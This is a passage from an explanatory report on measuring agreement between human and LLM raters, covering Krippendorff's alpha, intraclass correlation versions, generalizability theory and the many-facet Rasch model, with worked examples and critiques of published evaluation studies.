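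For the four memos, the average squared difference between two lawyers' scores for the same memo is 3.5. The average for any two of the twelve scores is 6.9. Interval alpha is 1 − 3.5/6.9 = 0.49, which means that the squared difference between two scores for the same memo is, on average, about half that between two scores picked at random from the twelve.

Alpha works with any number of raters. It also works with missing ratings, and Stanford AIMS Lab's comparison of Cohen's kappa, weighted kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha lists it as the only one of the four that does. Alpha can mislead when researchers don't report which type they used, because the choice can change the result a great deal. It also describes individual ratings, so it can make a panel's average look less reliable than it is.

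*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between these coefficients matters. The team built a university chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions on a scale of 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the university's documents support the answer) and correctness (whether the answer is accurate). The groundedness figures cover only 39 questions, because a filter blocked the other four before the chatbot could consult any documents.

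| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters gave the same score | 89.7% | 55.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Linear weighted kappa, average of pairs | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.894 | 0.687 |

The choice between Fleiss' kappa and alpha hardly matters for groundedness, because the raters gave identical scores to most answers. For correctness, Fleiss' kappa is 0.17 below alpha. Farinas and colleagues explain that raters were often split between 1 and 2, and Fleiss' kappa counts adjacent scores as full disagreement. Alpha suits an ordered scale better, so its higher figure is fairer. Even so, the raters were unanimous on little more than half the answers. Farinas and colleagues describe the agreement as strong and treat the human consensus as a stable reference for testing an LLM judge. The groundedness figures support this much better than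 the correctness figures do.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures agreement between numerical scores. Like other coefficients for scores, it takes the size of disagreements into account. It can also separate differences in severity, where one rater scores everything lower than colleagues do, from all other disagreement, such as when a lawyer happens to like one particular memo.

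The calculation starts from three mean squares, which measure how much the scores vary for different reasons. For the memos, they are:

- **Artefacts (MSA):** The memos' averages are 8, 6, 4 and 6, and their squared distances from the overall average of 6 add up to 8. Multiplying by the three raters and dividing by 3, one less than the number of memos, gives 8.
- **Raters (MSR):** The raters' averages are 7, 6 and 5, and their squared distances from 6 add up to 2. Multiplying by the four memos and dividing by 2, one less than the number of raters, gives 4.
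- **Error (MSE):** If severity were the only source of disagreement, Rater A would score each memo one point above its average and Rater C one point below. The squared departures from that pattern add up to 6. Dividing by 6, which is 3 × 2, gives 1.

The ICC has several versions, with names such as ICC(2,1). The table gives four of them, with formulas from *ICCDesign* (2026), a software package for reliability studies. Here n is the number of artefacts, 4, and k is the number of raters, 3.

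| Version | Formula | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | (MSA − MSE) / (MSA + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE)) | 7/12.25 = 0.57 | How far to trust one lawyer's score as it stands |
| ICC(3,1) | (MSA − MSE) / (MSA + (k − 1)MSE) | 7/10 = 0.70 | How well one lawyer separates the memos, ignoring severity |
| ICC(2,k) | (MSA − MSE) / (MSA + (MSR − MSE)/n) | 7/8.75 = 0.80 | How far to trust the average of three lawyers as it stands |
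| ICC(3,k) | (MSA − MSE) / MSA | 7/8 = 0.875 | How well the average of these three lawyers separates the memos, ignoring severity |

In the name of an intraclass correlation, such as ICC(2,k), the first part describes the design. A 2 means the raters are treated as a sample from a larger pool, such as all qualified lawyers, and a 3 means they are the only raters of interest. The second part is 1 for a single rater's score and k for the average of k raters' scores. Averages are more reliable because some of the raters' errors cancel out.

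The formulas in the table also differ in the kind of agreement they measure. ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, so differences in severity lower them, while ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) measure consistency, which severity doesn't affect. If Rater C had given every memo three points fewer, the consistency figures would be the same. But ICCDesign also gives absolute-agreement versions for fixed raters, with the same formulas as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k). Readers therefore can't tell which kind of agreement a paper measured if it mentions only a "two-way mixed model", the technical name for the design with fixed raters.

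ICC(1,1) is for designs in which different raters score different artefacts and severity can't be separated from other errors. For the memos it is 0.54. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) suggest calculating all three single-score versions. If they are nearly equal, the raters have no important differences in severity. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, as with 0.70 and 0.57 here, some raters are systematically more generous than others, and Liljequist and colleagues consider ICC(1,1) misleading in that case.

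Interval alpha is 0.49, close to ICC(1,1) and ICC(2,1), because it also describes single ratings and counts differences in rater severity as disagreement. With many more than four memos, it would be even closer to ICC(1,1).

Which version of the ICC to use depends on how the scores will be used. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that researchers whose data set contains averages of several raters' judgements should report the reliability of those averages. By that reasoning, the right figure for a panel score is ICC(2,k) or ICC(3,k). *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of automated grading, instead uses ICC(2,1) to measure single grading passes, because "nobody grades three times in production". It also requires absolute agreement, on the grounds that judges in a benchmark should assign the same score, not just the same ranking.

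Absolute agreement is also needed when a score of 75 decides whether someone passes, or when different panels score different memos. Consistency is enough if the same three lawyers score everything and only the order matters. The figure of 0.875 is the wrong one to report if the organiser then hires Rater C alone to score next year's memos, since Rater C will probably give them lower scores than the panel would have.

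### Two very different numbers for one panel

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports two very different figures for agreement within one panel of raters. The researchers built CoDaS, an AI system that looks for signs of disease in data from fitness trackers. Fifteen experts scored manuscripts written by CoDaS and competing systems from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, without knowing which system had written each one. The reliability analysis uses 21 review sessions, each comparing the same three systems.

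Overall ordinal alpha was 0.443, while ICC(3,k) was 0.888. By the usual standards, this alpha is too low even for tentative conclusions and this ICC is excellent. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to reviewers' severity, since they used the scale differently but "agreed strongly on which systems were better or worse".

That is only part of the explanation, because ICC(3,k) also describes an average, whereas alpha describes single ratings. The study's second panel makes it possible to see how much each difference matters. Twelve doctors rated 17 possible biomarkers on seven dimensions, and Kim and colleagues published the single-rater ICC as well. Three of the dimensions were:

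| Dimension | Ordinal alpha | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Confidence to act on the result | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Most of the gap comes from averaging rather than from differences in the doctors' severity. ICC(3,1) ignores those differences, but it is only 0.02 to 0.10 higher than alpha across the seven dimensions. Moving from one doctor to the average of twelve adds another 0.32 to 0.51. Individual doctors did not agree closely even on how the biomarkers compared with one another.

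The first panel's other results suggest something similar. Kim and colleagues compared the rankings of each pair of reviewers, which removes any effect of severity, and found an average correlation of 0.646. This is decent agreement between individuals, but well below 0.888.

The high ICCs are still valid, because Kim and colleagues use the doctors' average ratings as their results, and ICC(3,k) is a suitable measure of how well those averages separate the biomarkers. The low alphas are a reason not to rely on any one doctor, but someone who read only that the panel had "excellent" reliability could easily conclude that one doctor would be enough.

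### How the range of quality changes the result

An ICC falls when the artefacts are alike, as most of the honours manuscripts may have been. If the lawyers had scored only memos 2 and 4, ICC(3,1) would be −0.5, even though their scores for each memo are within two points of each other and the error mean square is smaller than for all four memos. Both memos average 6, so there is no difference between the memos for the lawyers to detect. ICCDesign reports such negative values unchanged.

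An item that is easy to score can also inflate the ICC. If a blank page is added to the memos and all three lawyers give it 0, ICC(2,1) for the five items rises from 0.57 to 0.86, although the lawyers are no better at judging real memos. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* leaves two deliberately easy reference answers out of its agreement figures because they would inflate any statistic that included them.

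Alpha depends on the range in the same way. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports on two groups of four experts who rated counselling sessions. In the first group, pairs of experts gave the same overall score 42% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. In the second, the figures were 47% and 97%, so percent agreement was similar. Yet ordinal alpha was 0.24 for the first group and alpha was 0.52 for the second. The paper attributes the low figure to the narrow range of quality in the first group's sessions. The first group also rated only six sessions, compared with 24 for the second, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

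This makes it risky to compare coefficients from different studies. The experts who evaluated CoDaS had a fairly easy task in one respect, since CoDaS averaged 3.74 out of 5 and the other two systems averaged 2.12 and 1.63. Their ICC of 0.888 shows that they could separate these systems, but it doesn't show that they could separate three systems as good as CoDaS, as a benchmark's raters must once the weakest systems are no longer being compared.

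A low ICC on a narrow range of scores is still a problem for anyone who wants to rank those artefacts, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are careless. Researchers can help readers tell a narrow range from careless rating by publishing the spread of the scores and the typical size of the disagreements in points.

### Why a single figure is not enough

A coefficient from a small sample can be far from the value a larger sample would give. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the four memos, ICC(2,1) is 0.57, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.96, and ICC(2,k) is 0.80, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.99. These intervals are so wide that the panel could be nearly useless or nearly perfect.

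Four memos is a very small sample, but published figures can rest on fewer artefacts. For example, the physics instructors' first ICC for middling answers came from three students.

Intervals also show which differences between dimensions deserve an explanation. The twelve doctors in the wearable-data study agreed most on how easy a biomarker would be to measure (alpha 0.53, interval 0.35 to 0.61) and least on whether they would act on it (alpha 0.34, interval 0.13 to 0.49). The intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference is only weak evidence that doctors share a view of practicalities but not of clinical decisions.

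The bootstrap is a common method for finding an interval. The researcher draws artefacts at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculates the coefficient, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* draws whole questions, each with all its answers, because verdicts on answers to the same question are not independent. Drawing individual answers would overstate how much information the sample contains and usually make the interval too narrow.

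### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "good", mostly borrowed from a few sources. These include Cicchetti's 1994 guidelines for psychological assessment and Koo and Li's 2016 guideline on reporting ICCs. Another source is Krippendorff's limits for alpha, which come from content analysis, where readers sort texts into categories.

| Source | Lowest band | Middle bands | Highest band |
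|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40: poor | 0.40–0.59: fair; 0.60–0.74: good | 0.75 and above: excellent |
| Koo and Li | Below 0.50: poor | 0.50–0.75: moderate; 0.75–0.90: good | Above 0.90: excellent |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.667: do not use | 0.667–0.80: tentative conclusions only | 0.80 and above: reliable |

An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale but good on Koo and Li's, and an ICC of 0.45 is fair on Cicchetti's but poor on Koo and Li's. Authors can pick the scale that gives the better label, and some confuse the two by accident. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* prints Cicchetti's bands but credits them to Koo and Li. It then calls an ICC of 0.751 "good", which is correct on Koo and Li's actual scale but should be "excellent" on the one it prints.

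The conflict between Cicchetti's bands and Krippendorff's limit is more serious. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, uses Cicchetti's bands for the ICC and Krippendorff's limit for alpha. By these standards, 0.62 is good for an ICC but too low to draw conclusions from for an alpha. Yet alpha and the single-rater ICC are often close. For the second group of counselling experts, alpha was 0.52 and ICC(2,1) was 0.53.

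Some of this strictness makes sense because Krippendorff had in mind data that go straight into an analysis, often with one reader's category for each text, so the reliability of individual judgements matters. A panel that averages twelve raters can tolerate much more disagreement between them. But the ICC bands are the same for single raters and averages, so a panel can move from "fair" to "excellent" by reporting ICC(2,k) instead of ICC(2,1). The counselling experts' ICC(2,k) was 0.82.

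The thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch's widely used labels for kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect", were not based on evidence when they appeared in 1977. Farinas and colleagues use this kind of label when they call an alpha of 0.687 "substantial", although by Krippendorff's limits it would support only tentative conclusions. It is more useful to judge reliability by what the organisers intend to do with the scores. A reliability that is high enough to separate an excellent memo from a terrible one can be far too low to decide which of two good memos deserves a prize.

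### What a report should state

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises Koo and Li's guideline, under which authors should report the ICC with its model, whether it refers to single scores or averages, whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency, and its confidence interval. Authors who use an average should also state the number of raters it covers (k), since this could be 3 or 30. The number of artefacts also matters because it largely determines the width of the interval.

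Studies with a weighted rubric should report agreement for each dimension, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on one of them. In the wearable-data study, alpha for the fifteen experts was 0.579 on how well a manuscript acknowledged its limitations but 0.349 on whether others could reproduce the work. If a dimension with low agreement carries a large weight, it can make the total noticeably less reliable. The organisers should also calculate the ICC of the weighted total, since they will use it as ground truth.

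For yes-or-no criteria, the equivalent is to name the coefficient, report percent agreement beside it, and say how often raters marked the criterion as met. For the four memos, a full statement would be "ICC(2,k) = 0.80 for the average of three raters (two-way random effects, absolute agreement, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.99, four memos)." Most readers would not trust the 0.80 with an interval that wide.

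## Where disagreement comes from

The memo panel's organisers know from the ICC of 0.57 roughly how far to trust one lawyer's score, but they don't yet know why the lawyers disagree. The reason affects what they can do about it. They can add a point to all of Rater C's scores if Rater C is simply harsh, but no such correction exists if each lawyer prefers different memos.

### Splitting the variance into parts

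Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each possible source. It starts by splitting each score into parts. Rater C gave memo 3 a score of 2, while the average of all twelve scores was 6. The three lawyers' average for memo 3 was 2 points below that overall average, and Rater C's average for the four memos was 1 point below it. These two differences predict a score of 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The actual score was 1 point lower, and neither the memo's general quality nor Rater C's general severity explains that difference.

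The next step is to estimate the variance of each part. The mean squares from the ICC calculation were 8 for artefacts, 4 for raters and 1 for error. Some of the variation among averages is error too, so the calculation subtracts the error mean square first:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | (8 − 1) / 3 raters | 2.33 | 57% |
| Raters | (4 − 1) / 4 memos | 0.75 | 18% |
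| Remainder | 1 | 1.00 | 24% |

The artefacts' share, 57%, equals ICC(2,1). The other two rows show that severity accounts for less than half of the error, so correcting for it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

When the lawyers score several dimensions, the variance has seven parts instead of three. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for AI models, test items and raters. For artefacts (A), raters (R) and dimensions (D) it becomes:

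Variance of scores = A + R + D + AR + AD + RD + remainder

The pairs of letters are interactions, which are effects that depend on a particular combination.

| Part | What it means for the memos |
|---|---|
| A | Some memos are better overall |
| R | Some lawyers score lower throughout |
| D | All the lawyers tend to score some dimensions lower, such as reasoning |
| AR | A lawyer scores one particular memo unusually high or low across its dimensions |
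| AD | A memo has its own strengths and weaknesses, such as sound law but poor prose |
| RD | A lawyer is strict about one dimension only, such as clarity |
| Remainder | Everything else, including slips and reactions to one dimension of one memo |

Disagreement consists only of the remainder and the parts that involve raters. A large AD means that the memos have different profiles, which a rubric with several dimensions should detect.

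In *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, raters scored candidates for managerial positions on five dimensions. Differences between candidates accounted for 53% of the variance, candidates' individual profiles of strengths and weaknesses for another 30%, and raters' severity for only 3%. Most of the variation in a candidate's scores therefore came from the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, though someone who looked only at the amount of variation might have attributed it to the raters.

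Raters mattered much more in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, a study of supervisors who rated trainee ear, nose and throat doctors at work. Differences in supervisors' severity accounted for 10.8% of the variance, and their reactions to particular trainees for another 10.4%. Real differences between trainees accounted for 26.9%. The largest part, 40.1%, was a remainder that varied from one encounter to the next. Some of that remainder is probably not error, because a trainee's performance can change from day to day.

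Raters can be equally strict on average and still disagree about individual participants. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* reports a rater component of zero for one pair of simulated emergencies, so the raters' average strictness didn't differ. But the interaction between raters and participants was above zero, which suggests that the raters ranked the participants differently. Comparing only the raters' averages would not have revealed this disagreement.

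In the table of memos, each lawyer scored each memo only once, so the method can't show whether Rater C's missing point on memo 3 came from a settled dislike of that memo or a careless moment. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that only repeated ratings can separate an interaction between rater and memo from random error. If Rater C scored the memo again a month later, without remembering the first score, and gave it another 2, that would suggest a settled opinion.

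### The habits behind the numbers

Severity is the easiest habit to find, because it shows up in a rater's average. Trained raters can differ very little in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared human and LLM scoring of English-language school essays. The average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most generous of 11 LLM judges was 15% to 33%. This comparison is unfair to the models, because the extremes of a group of 11 are bound to be further apart than two raters. On a fairer measure of spread, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

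A correlation can completely miss differences in how severely raters score. On essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, 12 LLM judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and the most generous judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

The halo effect is harder to detect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner who lets a student's communication skills influence the marks for other skills. If one lawyer admires a memo's prose and also raises its scores for correctness and reasoning, AR grows. But if all three lawyers do this, their shared impression increases A and shrinks AD. The panel then looks more reliable, even though its scores no longer measure the dimensions separately.

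As with faults that count twice, a high correlation between dimensions doesn't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli removed the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then checked whether what remained of a judge's marks still rose and fell together across dimensions. Asking an LLM judge to score each dimension in a separate request halved this remaining correlation. Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained people.

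Some raters avoid extreme scores. Suppose three memos deserve 2, 6 and 10, and a cautious lawyer gives them 4, 6 and 8. The lawyer is too generous to the worst memo and too harsh on the best. These errors cancel out in the lawyer's average, so they appear in AR but not in R. The lawyer still ranks the memos correctly, but has less influence on the panel's average than a colleague who uses the whole scale.

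Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. A lawyer may become stricter after reading several excellent memos, or more lenient when tired. Unless the organisers record when each score was given, they cannot separate drift from the interactions or the remainder. The problem is worse if every lawyer reads the memos in the same order and tires at the same rate, because the later memos will get higher scores than they deserve and no agreement statistic will reveal it.

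LLM judges can drift suddenly when a developer replaces one version with another. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched versions between two year groups could mistake that change for a rise or fall in students' writing ability.

Finally, a rater may react to a specific artefact in a way that the other raters don't. One lawyer may have lost a case with the argument that a memo recommends, and another may know of a recent judgment that the others have missed. Both reactions count as AR in the statistics, although the second lawyer may be the only one who is right.

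### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory describes a set of scores as a whole. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates each rater's severity and each artefact's quality, adjusting the latter for who scored it. It extends Georg Rasch's model for exams with right and wrong answers, which predicted a candidate's chance of answering correctly from the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. The "facets" are additional influences, such as raters.

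The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of summaries, is:

log(P(k + 1) / P(k)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower. On the right, θ is the artefact's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of the dimension, and τ is the threshold for moving from score k to the next one up.

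Suppose a memo has a quality of 1.0, clarity has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.3. For a generous lawyer with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0. If this lawyer is choosing between a 6 and a 7, the chance of a 7 is 73%. For a severe lawyer with a severity of +0.5, the right side is 0 and the chance is 50%. The software works backwards from the scores to find the values that best fit them.

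Each step has its own threshold, so the model doesn't require going from 6 to 7 to be as hard as going from 9 to 10. Some versions also give each rater separate thresholds, which can be used to identify raters who avoid extreme scores. Their thresholds are far apart because an artefact has to be much better or worse before they score it outside the middle of the scale.

The raters' work has to overlap. If Raters A and B score one batch of memos while C and D score another, low scores in the second batch could come from harsh raters or poor memos. The model can separate these two causes if B and C also score some of the same memos, because those shared memos link the two pairs.

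McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the model to the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Hawks are harsh examiners and doves are generous ones. The data covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it without conferring, so any difference between their marks had to come from the examiners. Even with this much data, the results of one pair of consecutive exam sessions fell into 19 groups of examiners with no links between them.

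Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance that the model explained, examiners for 12% and tasks for 1%. Adjusting for examiners' severity would have changed the results of 419 doctors, a small share of the candidates. Of all candidates, 2.6% would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

In other exams severity matters far more. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study by Harasym and colleagues of a communication skills exam, in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variance and students' ability for 10.3%. The 44% isn't directly comparable with the 12% from the Royal Colleges' exam, because McManus and colleagues' percentages leave out the variance their model couldn't explain, but the ratios are easier to compare. Candidates accounted for about seven times as much variance as examiners in the Royal Colleges'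 exam, whereas examiners accounted for about four times as much as students in the communication exam.

Raters seem to be fairly consistent in how severely they score. McManus and colleagues estimated examiners' severity separately for earlier and later sessions, and the two estimates correlated at 0.60 for examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates. For those who had seen fewer than 40, the correlation was only 0.13, so adjusting for the severity of a rater who has scored only a few artefacts may make the scores less accurate.

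*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries, most of them written by AI systems. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After adjustment, two systems that OpenAI had trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its ratings from a severe rater who preferred the middle of the scale.

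This shows how a leaderboard might depend on who scored which system, but the new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because a joint model didn't work with their data. Separate models don't automatically have the same zero point, so part of the change in ranking could come from fitting the models separately.

The Rasch model can also reveal problems that agreement statistics miss. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs judge social media comments on a set of questions about hate speech. The LLMs agreed fairly well on the question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but the thresholds between its five answer options were out of order. At least one option was therefore never the most likely choice, however violent the comment, so the question didn't work as a five-point scale.

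The standard model assumes that each rater is equally severe towards every artefact and that this severity doesn't change as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a version that relaxes both assumptions. The standard model also measures severity only against other raters, so it can't distinguish a harsh rater from one who correctly marks down mistakes that the others missed.

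### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

HealthBench includes physician-written criteria and a large set of labels, each recording whether a physician thought an answer met a criterion. Researchers use these labels to check automated graders. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of them from 186 physicians. These cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of cases have exactly two labels.

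| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians explain a small share of the disagreement, so unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

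The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They largely read it as disagreement, describing it as a mixture of physicians' reactions to particular cases and random inconsistency. Suppose, however, that two physicians apply one criterion to 100 answers and find that the same 50 meet it. The physician and the criterion would each account for 0% of the variance and the remainder for 100%, even though the physicians agreed about every answer.

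The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the "unexplained" 81.8% of the variance is disagreement between physicians. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the share of physician pairs who disagree. That share was 22.0%, so the variance within cases was 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so about 61% of it comes from physicians judging the same case differently. The other 39% comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on. The criterion can account for at most 15.8 points of that 39%, so at least 23 points of the "unexplained" variance come from differences between answers that physicians recognised.

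Agreement beyond chance leads to a similar conclusion. Physicians marked 77% of the labels as met, so two labels picked at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Physicians actually disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which puts agreement beyond chance at roughly 0.37. This is poor for individual labels, but much better than one would expect from a remainder of 81.8%.

Physicians disagreed more on borderline answers than on clearly good or bad ones. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of "met" labels as a measure of an answer's quality. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. Much of this pattern is circular, because a case on which two physicians disagree has a share of 50%. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality measure, the pattern remained, but the measure explained only about 3% of the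 variation in disagreement.

The finding on missing context is more useful. For part of the data, a separate group process had already tagged each question by the kind of uncertainty it involved:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently had little trouble agreeing on how a chatbot should handle a question that medicine can't settle. They disagreed twice as often when they had to guess the user's meaning or circumstances. Physicians who imagine different patients can reasonably judge the same answer differently.

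Question writers can supply missing facts, so this kind of disagreement is partly avoidable. But the questions may not account for the whole effect. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the group of cases about whether the chatbot should seek more context, and those criteria may be harder to apply. The uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

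Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments, but no physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

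### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Severity contributed much more to disagreement in the mental health study that used Cicchetti's bands for its ICCs. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), four language models wrote 360 responses to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Three psychiatrists who had practised with the rubric together rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

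Agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Raters disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but the gap was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, and the scores suggest that this was because some raters were consistently more severe than others. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues infer that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low, but a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one of two raters gave every response a 4 and the other gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had distinguished between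 any two responses. In generalizability theory, the disagreement on boundaries is mostly RD, severity on one particular dimension.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists explained their standards. Rater A put safety first and accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Rater B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help. Rater C emphasised users' varied cultures and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

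Jafari and colleagues conclude that the gaps reflect "coherent but incompatible" clinical outlooks, and that averaging the scores erases them. The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries is about 3.2. On the rubric, a 3 means the chatbot gives a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive. Neither Rater A nor Rater C thought this described the typical response, so the average is close to meaningless as a measure of how good the responses were.

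Averaging does less damage to comparisons between responses. Rater C gave nearly all of them the same score, so including Rater C lowers nearly every average by a similar amount and hardly changes the order. The averaged ranking mostly reflects the differences Raters A and B saw between the responses. It doesn't show Rater C's objection, but that objection applied to almost every response, so it would have done little to separate them.

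The rubric may have caused some of the conflict. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care where needed. A response that has no disclaimer, stays within its role and recommends a doctor fits neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the referral. If the disclaimer had been a separate yes-or-no criterion, the raters would probably have agreed almost perfectly on whether it was there. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much it should count, but the organisers could settle that openly by choosing a weight instead of leaving the disagreement hidden in the scores.

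The scores for harm also fit badly with the paper's account of Rater C as consistently sceptical. Rater C's averages were high, at 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for its likelihood. On the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C considered the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues instead read the high averages as a sign that Rater C saw the most danger. That would mean Rater C thought the typical response was likely to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe of answers from mainstream chatbots. Rater C was therefore strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm.

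The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from other differences between the raters. For example, Rater A had four years of clinical experience and Rater B had thirteen, which might have affected their scores. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they rated the responses, so they could have found good reasons for scores they gave by habit. None of them rated a response twice, so it is unknown how consistent each rater was. A dispute about disclaimers can't explain why agreement was also poor on active listening. One possible reason is that most of the responses were fairly good, which lowers an ICC.

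Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and call their result an existence proof that needs replication. The result is good evidence that experts can apply different standards even after practising together, and that averaging their scores can hide this. It is weaker evidence that no rubric could have brought them closer. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, ask about their views before they see any responses, and have them rate some responses twice. If psychiatrists who share an outlook agreed closely with one another but not with the rest, the case for principled disagreement would be much more convincing.

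## How panels raise agreement: training, more raters and settling disputes

The three psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session before rating the responses, but their agreement was still poor. Practising together can clarify what a rubric means, but it may do little to resolve disagreements about what good work is. Organisers who want a more reliable panel score can also hire more raters or change how they combine the scores. Some of these methods raise the agreement statistic without making the panel score more accurate.

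### Training the raters

To train the lawyers, the organisers could have them study the rubric and score five practice memos alone. The organisers then compare the scores and ask lawyers whose scores are far apart to explain their reasons. Perhaps Rater A thinks a one-line mention of the other side's argument counts as answering it, and Rater C doesn't. The rubric doesn't settle this, so the organisers revise its wording and the lawyers score new memos.

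Each lawyer then takes a test, scoring a set of memos for which the organisers already have agreed scores. Only those whose scores come close enough go on to the real memos. PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials, requires the people who rate the trials' quality to pass a test of this kind. Later, the organisers can slip a few memos from the test set into the real batches to check whether the lawyers' scoring has drifted.

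The physics instructors followed part of this sequence. Tang and colleagues report that the instructors practised before each round on answers outside the study and rewrote the rubric between the two rounds. Keeping practice answers out of the results matters because raters who have just discussed an answer will naturally agree about it.

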